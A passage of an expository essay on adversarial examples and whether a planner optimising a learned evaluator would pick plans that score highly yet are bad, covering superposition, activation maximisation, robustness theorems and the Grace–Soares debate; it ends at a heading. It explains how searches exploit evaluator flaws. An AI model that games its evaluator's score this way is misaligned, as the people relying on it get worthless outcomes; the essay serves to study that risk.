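Training makes the read-out correct on the training inputs but constrains it much less on other inputs. Suppose a layer has only two activations, one for transparency and one for facets. Every diamond in the training set has both, so h = (1, 1), and nothing else in the set has either, so h = (0, 0). The read-outs (0.5, 0.5), (1, 0) and (3, −2) all give 1 for every diamond and 0 for everything else in the set, so all three have zero training error. For a clear lump of glass without facets, h = (1, 0), and the read-outs give 0.5, 1 and 3. The third therefore gives the glass three times the score of a diamond.

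This is a small example of Yudkowsky's argument about smiles, and it also shows the inductive bias of gradient descent. Gradient descent that starts from zero ends at (0.5, 0.5), because every update adds a multiple of some training input's activations, and these all lie along (1, 1). This is the mildest of the three read-outs, but it still gives 2 to an input with h = (4, 0), and no label in the training set prevents the earlier layers from producing a 4 from a strange input.

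### Superposition and interference

Networks often have to represent more concepts than they have dimensions. ResNet-18, an image classifier, picks among 1,000 categories using 512 activations, and the language model Llama 3 8B picks among more than 128,000 tokens using 4,096. A space with d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to each other, so if a network stores more than d concepts, some of their directions must overlap. Researchers call this *superposition* and call the stored concepts *features*.

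If a_i is the strength of feature i in an input, and every direction has length 1, the read-out for feature j is

v_j · h = a_j + Σ a_i (v_j · v_i), summed over all the other features i.

The first term is what the evaluator should measure. The sum is *interference* from other features active at the same time. Interference is usually small because most features are absent from most inputs, so the network can store many more features while losing little accuracy.

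Suppose 40 features unrelated to diamonds each overlap the diamond direction by 0.1. A real diamond with none of these features gives a read-out of 1, while an input with all 40 and no diamond gives 40 × 0.1 = 4.

Ordinary inputs would hardly ever reveal this. If each of the 40 features is active 5% of the time, independently of the others, a typical input has about two of them, which together add about 0.2 to the read-out. Without a diamond, only about two inputs in 100,000 would reach a read-out of 1, and all 40 features would be active together about once in 10^52 inputs. A network can also learn to subtract a fixed amount and treat negative results as zero. Subtracting 0.3 removes the usual interference and leaves 0.7 for a real diamond, but the 40 features together still give 3.7. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) points out that the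 mathematics behind this kind of storage guarantees accurate recovery only for random combinations of features, not for combinations an attacker selects.

A plan that activates all 40 features and also produces a diamond scores 5, so the search will select it over a worthless plan that scores 4 when such a plan is possible. Ten of the features add as much to the score as one diamond. The search will therefore leave out the diamond only if the diamond and the features need the same limited resource, such as matter or energy, and the diamond uses more of it than ten features do.

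Many networks also rescale their activations to a fixed length, which removes much of the false diamond's advantage. If its 40 features are at right angles to each other, their combined activation has a length of √40, or about 6.3, so the rescaled read-out is 0.63. The diamond feature alone would give 1, the maximum, but real diamonds appear in scenes with other things. A diamond accompanied by nine features that don't overlap with it or each other has an activation of length √10 and a rescaled read-out of 0.32, half that of the false diamond.

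### Evidence that attacks use interference

Elhage and colleagues proposed this account of adversarial examples in 2022 in *Toy Models of Superposition*, a study of very small networks whose features the researchers had chosen. Gorton and Lewis repeated and extended the experiment. Their network is trained to compress 100 input features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct the input. When most features are usually absent, the network stores more than 20 of them, so the researchers could control superposition by changing how often features appeared. They trained 30 networks this way and attacked each with changes 10% as large as the average input. Networks with more features per dimension were generally more vulnerable, although vulnerability dipped where the network arranged its features in opposite pairs.

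Gorton and Lewis also ran the experiment in reverse and found that training the small networks to withstand attacks reduced the number of features per dimension. Of the two networks they compared in detail, the ordinary one had about twice as much average interference as the robust one. Nobody can measure superposition directly in ResNet-18, so they measured the error of a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that tries to reconstruct the first one's activations from a small number of features at a time. The error was lower for more robust versions of ResNet-18, as it would be if they had less superposition. Something else about robust networks might also make their activations easier to reconstruct, although Gorton and Lewis say they have no hypothesis for what.

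Stevinson and colleagues tested a more specific prediction, that interference determines which change an attacker should make. In their artificial task, an input contains some amount of evidence for each of k classes, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence. The network compresses the input into m dimensions, with m smaller than k, then scores every class. Since the researchers know the rule, they can check that an attack has changed the network's answer without changing the correct one.

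To move the network's answer from class j to class k, an attacker has to raise the difference between their scores, which is (v_k − v_j) · h. Adding a little evidence for some class i moves h along v_i, which changes the difference in proportion to v_i · (v_k − v_j). If the size of the total change is limited, the most effective attack changes the evidence for every class in proportion to this dot product, including classes other than j and k.

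The result can look odd. In an invented example, six classes have directions spaced 60 degrees apart in two dimensions, and an attacker wants the network to mistake class A for class B.

| Class and direction | Evidence before | Evidence after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 0° | 0.900 | 0.865 | 0.400 | 0.295 |
| B, 60° | 0.500 | 0.535 | 0.200 | 0.305 |
| C, 120° | 0.500 | 0.570 | −0.200 | 0.010 |
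| D, 180° | 0.500 | 0.535 | −0.400 | −0.295 |
| E, 240° | 0.500 | 0.465 | −0.200 | −0.305 |
| F, 300° | 0.500 | 0.430 | 0.200 | −0.010 |

The input still has far more evidence for A than for anything else, but the network now outputs B. The largest changes are to the evidence for C and F. These changes would look like noise to someone who didn't know the directions.

A planner could choose an input far from the original. If it can set each amount of evidence anywhere from 0 to 1 and searches for the highest score for B, it sets A, B and C to 1 and the others to 0. B's score is then 2, twice that of a pure example of B, while A and C each score only 1. The network confidently answers B, even though the input contains equal evidence for A, B and C.

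Stevinson and colleagues compared the predicted changes with those found by projected gradient descent, a standard method for making adversarial examples. They measured agreement by cosine similarity, which is 1 for changes in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. It was 0.97 with six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions, compared with about 0 for random changes. When the network had enough dimensions to keep all the classes at right angles, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded at any size they tried. When they forced only one class to stay at right angles to the others, attacks between the other classes did not change the evidence for that class.

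The account also explains why an attack on one network often works on another. Rotating all of a network's directions together does not change the overlaps between them, so it does not change the best attack either. In these experiments, the share of attacks that also worked on another network rose from 5% to 98% as the networks' arrangements of features became more similar. Designers who use a second evaluator to check the first therefore cannot assume that the two will make independent errors.

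For more realistic networks, the evidence is less direct. Stevinson and colleagues trained an image classifier on photographs in ten categories, then inserted a narrow layer just before its output to force the categories into superposition. As they narrowed this layer from ten dimensions to two, the classifier withstood fewer attacks, and more attacks transferred between copies trained from different starting points. Its accuracy on unaltered images also fell, from 81% to 54%. The researchers adjusted for this by dividing robustness by accuracy, but a classifier that is often wrong probably also has many correct answers that were nearly wrong and so are easier to flip, and the adjustment would not remove that effect. When they showed the altered images to the original classifier without the narrow layer, its scores shifted in similar ways, but the images did not fool it. The 2026 paper tests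 larger classifiers, some without an inserted layer, on four image collections and reports that successful attacks have the predicted structure.

Gorton and Lewis suggest that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. In an earlier version of their paper, Stevinson and colleagues show that it can't be the only one. They trained a network to do clock arithmetic, in which numbers wrap round at a fixed value. The network solved the task with sine and cosine waves, stored at right angles to each other. Attacks that disturbed those waves still fooled it, but never transferred to networks that used different frequencies. Stevinson and colleagues describe superposition as sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary, and say their account complements others, such as the view that networks rely on patterns in the data that are real but fragile. They also acknowledge that they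 engineered the superposition they studied, whereas in a real network unknown features interfere across many layers.

None of these experiments included a search for the input with the highest possible read-out. They show that interference produces errors that a search can exploit, but they don't measure how far a search could raise a concept's read-out in a large network.

### Activation maximisation, step by step

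Researchers who visualise features do carry out that search, mostly on image networks. They usually start from an image of random noise and follow the gradient of the feature's activation f(x) uphill. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* writes each step as

x ← x + η ∂f(x)/∂x,

where η is the size of the step. Researchers repeat this hundreds or thousands of times. The search climbs to a nearby peak, which need not be the highest one, so a different starting image can lead to a different result.

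Without further restrictions, the method tends to produce images that mean nothing to a person. Chris Olah and colleagues, whose 2017 article *Feature Visualization* made the technique widely known, described the typical result as "a kind of neural network optical illusion", full of noise and fine patterns to which the network responds strongly. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) describes a mismatch between the optimal image for a neuron and what makes sense to a human.

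The usual remedy is to reward the search for staying close to what photographs look like. Natural images are mostly smooth and have few extreme pixel values, so researchers subtract penalties and maximise, for example,

f(x) − λ₁‖x‖² − λ₂TV(x).

The first penalty discourages extreme pixel values. The second, *total variation*, adds up the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. The pixel row 0, 1, 0, 1 has a total variation of 3, while 0, 0, 1, 1 has a total variation of 1, so the penalty favours large shapes over fine texture. Researchers can also blur the image or shift it by a few pixels between steps, so that a pattern remains only if it still produces a high activation after the change.

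*SALVE* (2025), which presents a method for editing image networks, searches for images that maximise features extracted by a sparse autoencoder, with penalties and random transformations at every step. The transformations discourage fine artefacts and favour patterns that a person can interpret. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) instead treats an image as a sum of waves, fixes the strength of each wave, and lets the search change only their positions. This restriction is not enough to keep the result within the distribution of natural images, although the paper says it is. Photographs have a characteristic mixture of wave strengths, but an image with that mixture and random wave positions looks like a cloudy texture.

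These restrictions suit research that aims to find out what a feature stands for. They make the results less informative about maximisation, because a recognisable image comes partly from the feature and partly from the knowledge of photographs that researchers have built into the search. An evaluator doesn't contain that knowledge. A planner's world model provides some of it by excluding images or futures that no action could bring about, but it doesn't exclude fine patterns in general, since anyone with a printer can make them.

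Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, tested a much stronger restriction. They searched for a patch, covering a sixteenth of an image, that would make a classifier output a chosen category wherever they pasted it. They adjusted the internal activations of an image generator instead of pixels, so the search mostly covered things the generator could draw. In one case, they wanted the classifier to mistake a bee for a fly. A patch made by adjusting pixels had fine patterns and no coherent objects, but the generator's patch had coloured circles, which suggested that a traffic light might work. Pasting a photograph of a traffic light into a picture of a bee changed the classifier's answer from bee, with 55% confidence, to fly, with 97% confidence.

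Casper and colleagues also tried patches that were ordinary photographs of the target category. The classifier's average confidence in that category was only 0.0024, far below its confidence with optimised patches of the same size. Of the seven methods they compared, adjusting pixels without the generator or any pressure towards realism was the least effective, so in that experiment searching through more natural images was better at finding the classifier's mistakes. This may not apply to searches for whole images, since a patch has to work against many backgrounds. Their optimised patches also worked when printed and photographed.

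The same search is harder on a language model's features because it has to replace whole tokens, whereas it can change a pixel's brightness slightly. The gradient is only a rough guide to which replacement will help. Kwa and colleagues found a token sequence that the Starling reward model scored far above ordinary answers, but they were maximising the final score, not the activation of a concept inside the model. Smoothness penalties have no direct counterpart for text, though a search can favour sequences to which a language model assigns high probability.

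### A typical face and the most face-like image

The images from these searches look very different from the output of an image generator, even when both networks have learned from the same photographs. A generator draws images with roughly the frequencies they have in its training data. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an image x among faces is

p(x | face) ∝ p(x) · p(face | x).

A face classifier estimates the second factor, the probability that a given image is a face. A search for the classifier's highest score therefore ignores the first factor, which is how common the image is in general. Suppose the classifier gives an ordinary portrait a 99% probability of being a face and a peculiar pattern 99.999%, but the pattern is 10^30 times less common. The search would always choose the pattern over the portrait, even though a generator of face images would produce the pattern about 10^30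 times less often.

Some generators let users move between these extremes by raising p(face | x) to a power w. This is the formula for the optimum under a KL penalty, with p(x) as the base distribution and w as 1/β. In the example, the pattern becomes more likely than the portrait when w exceeds about 6,900. One participant in the debate about faces said, without giving figures, that when planners are built from such generators, increasing the evaluator's weight produces plans that have higher predicted utility but are less realistic.

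### Grace, Soares and the most cat-like cat

That debate began with Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, which responds to Yudkowsky's claim that human value is fragile. He had argued that an AI whose goals left out just one component, such as boredom, might fill the future with repetitions of a single perfect moment. Grace answers that human faces could be called fragile for the same reason, since a face without a nose looks wrong, yet image generators hardly ever leave out the nose. She shows eight generated faces that she did not select, and says she once saw one made of neon green goo. In her view, a person writing down human values from memory forgets boredom in the way that a child drawing a face from memory forgets the nose, whereas a network that learns from a lot of data makes smaller errors of a different kind. Grace thinks that if AI learned her values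 as well as it has learned faces, it might plausibly carry them out better than she does.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute replied that he would be interested when the supposedly *most* face-like image looked human. Critics objected that nobody uses generators to find such an image. They added that setting a generator's random inputs to zero is a natural way to get its most probable face, and that the result looks normal. Soares's defenders answered by analogy that someone who wants a brilliant essay does not want the most probable one, which by some measures would be a single word repeated over and over.

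Others suggested looking for the most face-like image with the *discriminator*, the network that learns to tell real images from generated ones while a generator trains against it. This may be a poor test of a learned concept. *GAN Discriminators Don't Generalize?* discusses a finding about BigGAN, a generator of many kinds of image. Its discriminator was right about more than 98% of the training images, but did little better than chance on real images it had not seen. The BigGAN researchers suggested that it might have memorised its training images instead of learning what real images have in common. If a discriminator trained on faces does the same, we might learn very little about faces from the image it scores highest.

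The faces Grace cites are good evidence that networks can learn a complicated concept without missing any major part of it. That weakens the argument from missing components, but it doesn't answer Soares, because the faces were sampled rather than found by a search for the strongest activation. Grace's case depends on the difference between learned and intended values being small, and a difference that is small on typical inputs can be large on the input that a search selects. Faces are also an easy case, because people can recognise a bad face at once. They can't recognise a bad future as reliably, so some of the labels that teach an evaluator about good futures may be wrong. The gap in Soares's reply is the assumption that a capable AI would search for whatever most strongly activates its concept.

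A commenter in an earlier discussion suggested that adversarial examples might exist only where an attacker would look, so that an AI with an imperfect concept of the good would never come across them. The commenter proposed testing this by looking at the image that most strongly activates a classifier's concept of a cat. If that image looks like a cat, then by analogy a machine's perfect utopia might also be good. The commenter suspected that work on feature visualisation had already shown that the image does not look like a cat.

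An unrestricted search over pixels produced unrecognisable images for ordinary classifiers. Later results show that the outcome depends on the network and on which images the search can reach. Adding penalties and transformations to the search makes the images recognisable, and adversarial training of the network also makes them more recognisable. Bladon and Bent's search produced a face with an adversarial texture on top. When Casper and colleagues restricted the search to images that a generator could draw, the image most likely to suggest a fly to the network could be a set of coloured circles, which looked realistic enough but had nothing to do with flies.

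Failing the test is more informative than passing it. If a search finds noise that scores higher than every photograph of a cat, then a maximiser with access to that noise will rank it above a cat, whether or not something else scores higher still. But if the search finds a cat, it has only reached a nearby peak, and a wider search might find noise that scores higher.

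## Why such inputs may exist for every trained network

Whether designers should expect flaws of this kind in a new evaluator depends on three separate claims: the network scores some inputs far too highly, a search could find those inputs with a realistic amount of computing, and the inputs are bad by human standards, not merely strange. A flaw that no search can reach does no harm, and neither does an odd-looking plan that is as good as its score. Most of the evidence comes from small changes to classifiers' inputs, so we need a further argument to extend it to a planner that can change the whole input.

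### A large effect from many small changes

The simplest argument for existence needs only arithmetic. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights w₁ to w_n. An attacker adds e to each input with a positive weight and subtracts e from each input with a negative weight. The score then rises by

e · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_n|).

No input has changed by more than e, but the total effect grows with the number of inputs, n. If all the weights have the same size m, the score rises by e·m·n, whereas changes of the same size in random directions typically shift it by e·m·√n. The attack is therefore √n times as strong as random noise. This factor is 28 for a picture of a handwritten digit 28 pixels on a side, and about 388 for a colour image 224 pixels on a side, which has 150,528 values.

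In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) tested a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. When they changed every pixel by a quarter of the range from black to white, the error rate rose to 99%, although people could still read the digits. They argued that linearity also makes neural networks vulnerable, because engineers design them to behave almost linearly so that they are easy to train. A network trained on all ten digits got 89.4% of the altered images wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

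For a linear score, this shows that such inputs exist and how to find them, because the formula gives the attack. It doesn't show that every network must be vulnerable. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a network with enough hidden units can represent a function that stays constant around each training example, but that ordinary training doesn't require the network to learn one.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes the explanation. Many networks are exactly linear within each of a huge number of small regions, but the paper reports that an image and its adversarial version usually lie in different regions, and that the path between them crosses more boundaries than a path in a random direction. This rules out exact linearity along the path, but the attack only needs the gradient to stay roughly the same, and a path can cross many boundaries without the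 gradient changing much.

Attacks do seem to get easier in practice as the number of input dimensions grows. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) shrank high-resolution images to a series of smaller sizes, which changed the number of pixels but not the subject. Across a range of networks, including some designed for robustness, attacks succeeded with smaller distortions as the resolution rose. They also measured how much extra distortion was needed to force one particular wrong answer. This is closer to a planner's task, since a planner needs a high score for "diamond" and not just any mistake. The extra distortion was modest and shrank at higher resolutions.

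### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

According to some theorems, adversarial examples are unavoidable for any classifier. These theorems rely on *concentration of measure*, the fact that in many high-dimensional spaces almost every point lies close to any set that fills a reasonable share of the space. If a classifier divides such a space into a few large parts, most points must be near a part with a different label.

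Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues examine one such theorem, by Shafahi and colleagues, about images spread over a cube in which each pixel value runs from 0 to 1. If the classifier gives less than half of the cube to a class, an image from that class is either misclassified already or within distance ε of a misclassified one, with probability at least

1 − U · e^(−πε²) / (2πε),

where U is the highest density the class reaches anywhere in the cube. With U = 1 and ε = 1, this is 99.3%. In a cube with 150,528 dimensions, opposite corners are 388 apart, so a distance of 1 is tiny.

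The theorem's guarantee weakens as U grows. Suppose the images of a class use only half the range of every pixel value. They then fill only 1/2^n of the cube, U is 2^n, and the theorem guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 182, which means changing each value by nearly half its range. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that real image classes are packed into similarly small regions, which shrink exponentially as the resolution rises. The theorem's assumption therefore fails for the images that are easiest to attack. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the explanation lies in the geometry of the data or in the design of the networks.

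In *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) used synthetic data to avoid the uncertainty that comes with real data. They trained a network to tell which of two concentric spheres a point was on, in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. After training on 50 million points, the network made no errors on 20 million test points. They then started from random points and followed the gradient towards a wrong answer, rescaling the point after each step to keep it on its own sphere. This search found errors. On the inner sphere, they were on average only 0.18 from the starting point, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

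All three claims hold here without relying on human perception, because an input's length determines its correct label. Gilmer and colleagues also prove that, for any classifier with accuracy p on the inner sphere in n dimensions, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most roughly Φ⁻¹(p)/√n, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% gives a limit of 0.10. Doubling that limit would require an error rate below two in a million, and even an error rate of one in ten million raises it only to 0.23. The trained networks came close to this limit.

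A simpler network in the same study shows how such rare errors arise. It computes

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀²,

where the z's are the point's coordinates along 500 learned axes, and answers "outer" if the total exceeds 1. It is right about every point only if each α lies between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, 325 of the 500 were outside that range, yet Gilmer and colleagues put its error rate at about 10⁻²⁰. A random point has a little of every coordinate, so the α's that are too high and those that are too low cancel out. A point along a single bad axis gets no such help. Random testing would never find that point, but a search that follows the gradient goes almost straight to it.

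The theorem applies only to classifiers that make some errors, and those errors can be avoided. When Gilmer and colleagues trained the simpler network on 50 million points instead of one million, every α was in range and the adversarial examples disappeared. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another method that gives a near-perfect robust classifier for the two spheres. But ordinary training doesn't reliably keep a perfect solution. Gilmer and colleagues started one network with every α correct, and the errors returned within 1,000 further training steps because training improved the average case while making the worst case worse.

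### Random networks and what training adds

Other theorems concern untrained networks. In *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) give each weight a random value and ask how far an input must move to change the sign of the output. For an input with d values and length √d, the output and the length of the gradient are both typically around 1, and the gradient hardly changes over a large region around the input. A single step of length about 1 is therefore enough to flip the sign. That step is only 1/√d of the input's length, or about a quarter of one per cent for the colour image with 150,528 values, ignoring constants.

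The proof requires the number of hidden units to grow more slowly than exponentially in d. For networks of *ReLU* units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise, the number of units must also be somewhat larger than d. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extends the result to ReLU networks with any fixed number of layers, as long as no layer is extremely narrow compared with the widest. The paper also proves that some limit on depth is necessary, because if the number of layers grows fast enough with d, a random network computes almost the same output for every input and an attacker cannot flip it.

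These theorems show both that adversarial examples exist and how to find them. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) mentions an earlier proof that they exist for convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, but that proof gives no way to find them. None of this shows that the inputs are bad, since a random network has learned no concept that could be wrong. Bartlett and colleagues also leave open whether networks remain nearly linear after training.

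*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) partly answers this question for small trained networks. It identifies settings in which a trained two-layer ReLU network is vulnerable to small input changes, even though a robust network of the same type could classify all the training data correctly. With long enough training, the network tends toward a solution that separates the training examples with the smallest possible weights. A network with small weights can still be sensitive to its input, and in these settings every solution that training can converge to is vulnerable. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) proves a similar result in a setting where the same tendency also helps the network classify new examples correctly. The vulnerability in these cases comes from the training method, so a different method might avoid it.

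### How large a robust network has to be

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, guessed in 2018 that the smallest network that classifies every slightly altered image correctly is bigger than the smallest one that gets most images right. He thought that training a large enough network on enough data could probably remove the flaws. Yudkowsky had predicted that no realistic amount of computing would remove them all.

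Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved something close to the first half of Christiano's guess. They measure robustness by the *Lipschitz constant* L, the most that the output can change per unit of change in the input. If a network with p parameters fits n training examples with d values each, then, ignoring constants and logarithms,

L ≥ √(nd/p).

With a million examples of 100 values each, a network with a million parameters must have an L of about 10 or more. Lowering L to 1 takes 100 million parameters, 100 times as many as it takes just to fit the data.

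The proof starts with one function, chosen before anyone sees the data. In high dimensions, a function with a small L takes nearly the same value almost everywhere, so the chance that it matches n random labels is at most about e^(−nd/L²). A network with p parameters can represent roughly e^p different functions. One of them is likely to match only if p is at least about nd/L², which means L must be at least about √(nd/p).

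The theorem has three assumptions. First, the parameters must not be astronomically large, and the output must vary smoothly with them. Second, the inputs must come from a distribution with the concentration property, or from a mixture of such distributions. Third, the labels must contain some noise, and the network must fit the training data with an error below the noise level. The law therefore does not apply to a network that stops training before it begins to fit the noise. Later papers, including *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) and *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026), relax the conditions on the data. The second also covers examples that depend on one another.

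Bubeck and Sellke compare the law with earlier experiments on handwritten digits, and call the comparison highly speculative. Each image has 784 pixels, but the images vary in far fewer independent ways, perhaps 15 to 150, so the law requires between one million and ten million parameters. In the experiments, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about three million. For ImageNet, a collection of 14 million photographs, the same reasoning gives 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the robust networks of the time had fewer than a billion.

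The law implies that an evaluator too small for its data must be steep in some places, though steepness alone does not mean that a search will find a bad plan there. Size is therefore necessary for robustness under the theorem's assumptions. The theorem does not show that size is sufficient, and a large evaluator can also be steep.

### Useful patterns that people do not notice

In the theorems, adversarial examples are a side effect of geometry or size. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) traces many of them to the data. The paper calls a feature *useful* if it correlates with the correct label, *robust* if the correlation survives the worst change an attacker is allowed to make, and *non-robust* if the attacker can destroy or reverse the correlation. A faint texture that tends to appear in photographs of cats would be useful but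 non-robust. Because training rewards only accuracy, it does not favor ears over the texture.

To test this, they took a photograph of, say, a dog and altered it slightly until an ordinary classifier classified it as a cat. They labelled the altered photograph "cat" and added it to a new training set. They did this for the whole collection, so almost every label looked wrong to a person. They then trained a second network only on these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

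| Labels in the training set | CIFAR-10 (small images, ten categories) | A reduced version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, wrong label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, each category always given the same wrong label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would get 10% of CIFAR-10 images right. In the bottom row, everything a person can see in the training images points to the wrong answer. If every dog is labelled "cat", a network that learned from visible shapes would call real dogs cats. The network must have got its correct answers from the faint patterns that the attack added, so these patterns must also occur in real photographs of cats.

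Ilyas and colleagues also built the opposite kind of training set. For each original photograph, they adjusted an unrelated image until it produced the same activations as the photograph in a network that already resisted attacks. This kept the features that the robust network used and made the others useless for predicting the label. Ordinary training on these images produced a fairly robust classifier. When they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network, the resulting classifier was accurate but had almost no robustness.

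*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) treats it as a serious possibility that the patterns a network responds to in such inputs are real regularities in the world that people are unable to recognise. A real regularity is a good clue for a classifier of ordinary photographs, but a planner's choices can break the connection between the clue and what it indicates. If a certain glitter usually accompanies diamonds, it is evidence of diamonds in a future that nobody has selected for glitter. A plan that produces the glitter directly produces no diamonds, however reliable the clue used to be. The patterns are therefore bad by the designers' standard whenever they merely accompany what the designers want and can occur without it.

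These results explain where many, but not all, adversarial examples come from. Ilyas and colleagues cite work by Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed attacks that do not use such patterns. A network trained on his altered images learns nothing useful about real ones.

### Why attacks carry over to other networks

Many attacks that fool one network also fool others, even those with different designs and different training images, and the second network often gives the same wrong answer as the first. If each network had only its own accidental bugs, attacks should rarely transfer this way. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* compares the networks to hastily written computer programs, which we would not expect to share the same bug. A commenter objected that programmers who attempt the same puzzle often do make the same mistake. They do so because something in the puzzle leads them to it, so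 the objection supports the idea of a common cause.

The study of non-robust features suggests that the cause may be faint patterns that different networks learn to rely on. Ilyas and colleagues used one network to make a set of altered, relabelled images, then trained five other designs on it. The first network's attacks most often fooled the designs that had learned most from these images, as we would expect if attacks transfer between networks that rely on the same patterns. Nakkiran's attacks, which avoid such patterns, did not transfer.

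Transfer therefore makes a new evaluator more likely to have flaws of a kind already seen in others. It also lets an attacker search for them on a copy. But if shared flaws come from the training data, designers can study them once and change the data, as was done to create the robust training set, whereas they would have to find unrelated bugs separately in every network.

### The case for shared concepts

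Some researchers draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same evidence that networks learn similar things. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argues that the world is structured so that any learner that has to make predictions, whether a person or a neural network, would arrive at much the same concepts. He calls these concepts *natural abstractions*. For example, a balloon contains an enormous number of gas molecules, but someone across the room can predict nearly everything that matters about it from its temperature, pressure and volume, because the other details have no effect at a distance. Diamond is a good candidate for a natural abstraction, since a regular lattice of carbon explains a stone's hardness, density and shine.

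If he is right, most of the astronomical number of possible categories that Yudkowsky counted will never arise in a trained network. Minyoung Huh and colleagues gave this hope some empirical support in 2024, in work on what they called the Platonic representation hypothesis. They reported that as vision and language models grow, they become more alike in which things they represent as similar.

Networks can agree with each other without agreeing with people, though. For example, different networks also converge on the faint patterns in the cat photographs. A network might also contain a natural abstraction without the evaluator reading out exactly that abstraction, since the read-out can pick up interference from other features or clues that usually go with the concept. And the argument is about the concept that best summarises the things that occur, so the input with the strongest activation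 need not be one of those things.

Evidence suggests that larger networks rely on clues more like the ones people use. Researchers measure *shape bias* with images in which shape and texture conflict, such as the outline of a cat filled in with elephant skin, and count how often the answer follows the shape. People follow it about 96% of the time. In the discussion of *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, one participant says that the preference for texture turned out not to hold at scale, and another quotes a figure of 87% for ViT-22B-384, an image network more than ten times the size of the language model GPT-2. They disagree about the cause. One suspects that researchers changed the design and training to improve this measure while also making the networks bigger. The other credits scale but still expects adversarial examples to remain and merely look less weird to us.

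Another commenter doubts that concepts like "a profitable business plan" have smooth boundaries, because a tiny change to a plan can alter how a firm behaves and so greatly change the outcome. In that case, no evaluator of realistic size could be right everywhere, and a search would favour the places where it is wrong. Another participant replied that some function from plans to profits exists, and that our failure to approximate it seems to be a limitation of our tools. Both can be true, and anyone building the evaluator with today's tools would still face the problem. The objection is weaker for the diamond-maker, because a small change to a stone rarely alters whether it is a diamond, even if a small change to a plan might alter how many diamonds the plan produces.

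### From a small change to the highest score

A network can have many adversarial examples and still lead a planner to the right choice. If a faint pattern adds the same amount to every score, a classifier may mistake glass for a diamond, but a planner would still choose a diamond with the pattern over glass with the pattern, as it would with the 40 interfering features. A small change can mislead the planner only if it raises the scores of bad plans more than those of good ones.

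With larger changes, the pattern can replace the diamond. Bubeck and colleagues warn that even a random network may behave in very complicated ways over distances comparable to the length of the input, and their theorem does not cover such distances. A few networks are simple enough that we can calculate the highest score exactly.

One example is the linear classifier of 3s and 7s. The image it scores highest as a 7 has a white pixel wherever the weight raises the score for a 7 and a black pixel wherever the weight lowers it. Goodfellow and colleagues print this pattern of signs because it is also the best small attack, and they remark that people would not readily connect it with the difference between the digits. The unrestricted maximum therefore exists and is easy to find, but it is not an image of a 7.

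The simpler network for the two spheres is more troubling, because its flawless version has no adversarial examples on either sphere. Its score for "inner" is 1 minus the weighted sum of squares. If the α's average 0.8, a typical point on the inner sphere scores 0.2. The centre, where every coordinate is zero, scores 1, though it isn't on either sphere. A network can therefore be accurate and robust on every real example and still give its highest score to an input that isn't a real example. A planner that could only produce points on the spheres would never reach the centre.

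If networks became less confident as inputs got stranger, their highest scores would stay near real examples. A participant in the discussion of *Ironing Out the Squiggles* mentions experiments in which networks did fall back towards an uninformative guess on unfamiliar inputs, but adds that these inputs were not chosen adversarially and that the effect needs more study. In some directions, however, the larger network of Gilmer and colleagues confidently places points more than 2 from the centre on the inner sphere, whose radius is 1. In the random ReLU networks of Bartlett and colleagues, doubling the input doubles the output, so there is no highest score unless something limits the inputs.

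A small Lipschitz constant keeps small changes to an image from altering the score much, but it still allows very different images to have very different scores. If the score can change by at most 0.05 per unit of distance, it could still differ by 6.5 between typical ImageNet photographs, which are about 130 apart. If real diamonds score between 0 and 1, that limit leaves plenty of room for something else to score higher.

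Some functions nevertheless always give their highest score to a real example. Bubeck and Sellke describe a smooth function made of small bumps, one around each training example, with the height of each bump set by the label. If the bumps do not overlap, nothing can score higher than the best training example. But such an evaluator gives zero to every plan far from its training examples, including plans better than any of them. Designers want a planner to find new plans, so they need an evaluator that gives high scores to plans it was never trained on.

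## Inputs that over-excite animal and human brains

Animals also have to respond well to things they have never met. A newly hatched herring gull gets food by pecking at its parent's bill, which it has to recognise without any labelled examples. If having to judge unfamiliar things leaves flaws in a network, it might leave similar flaws in a brain. Biologists had found one such flaw in gulls by 1950.

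### The gull chick and the red rod

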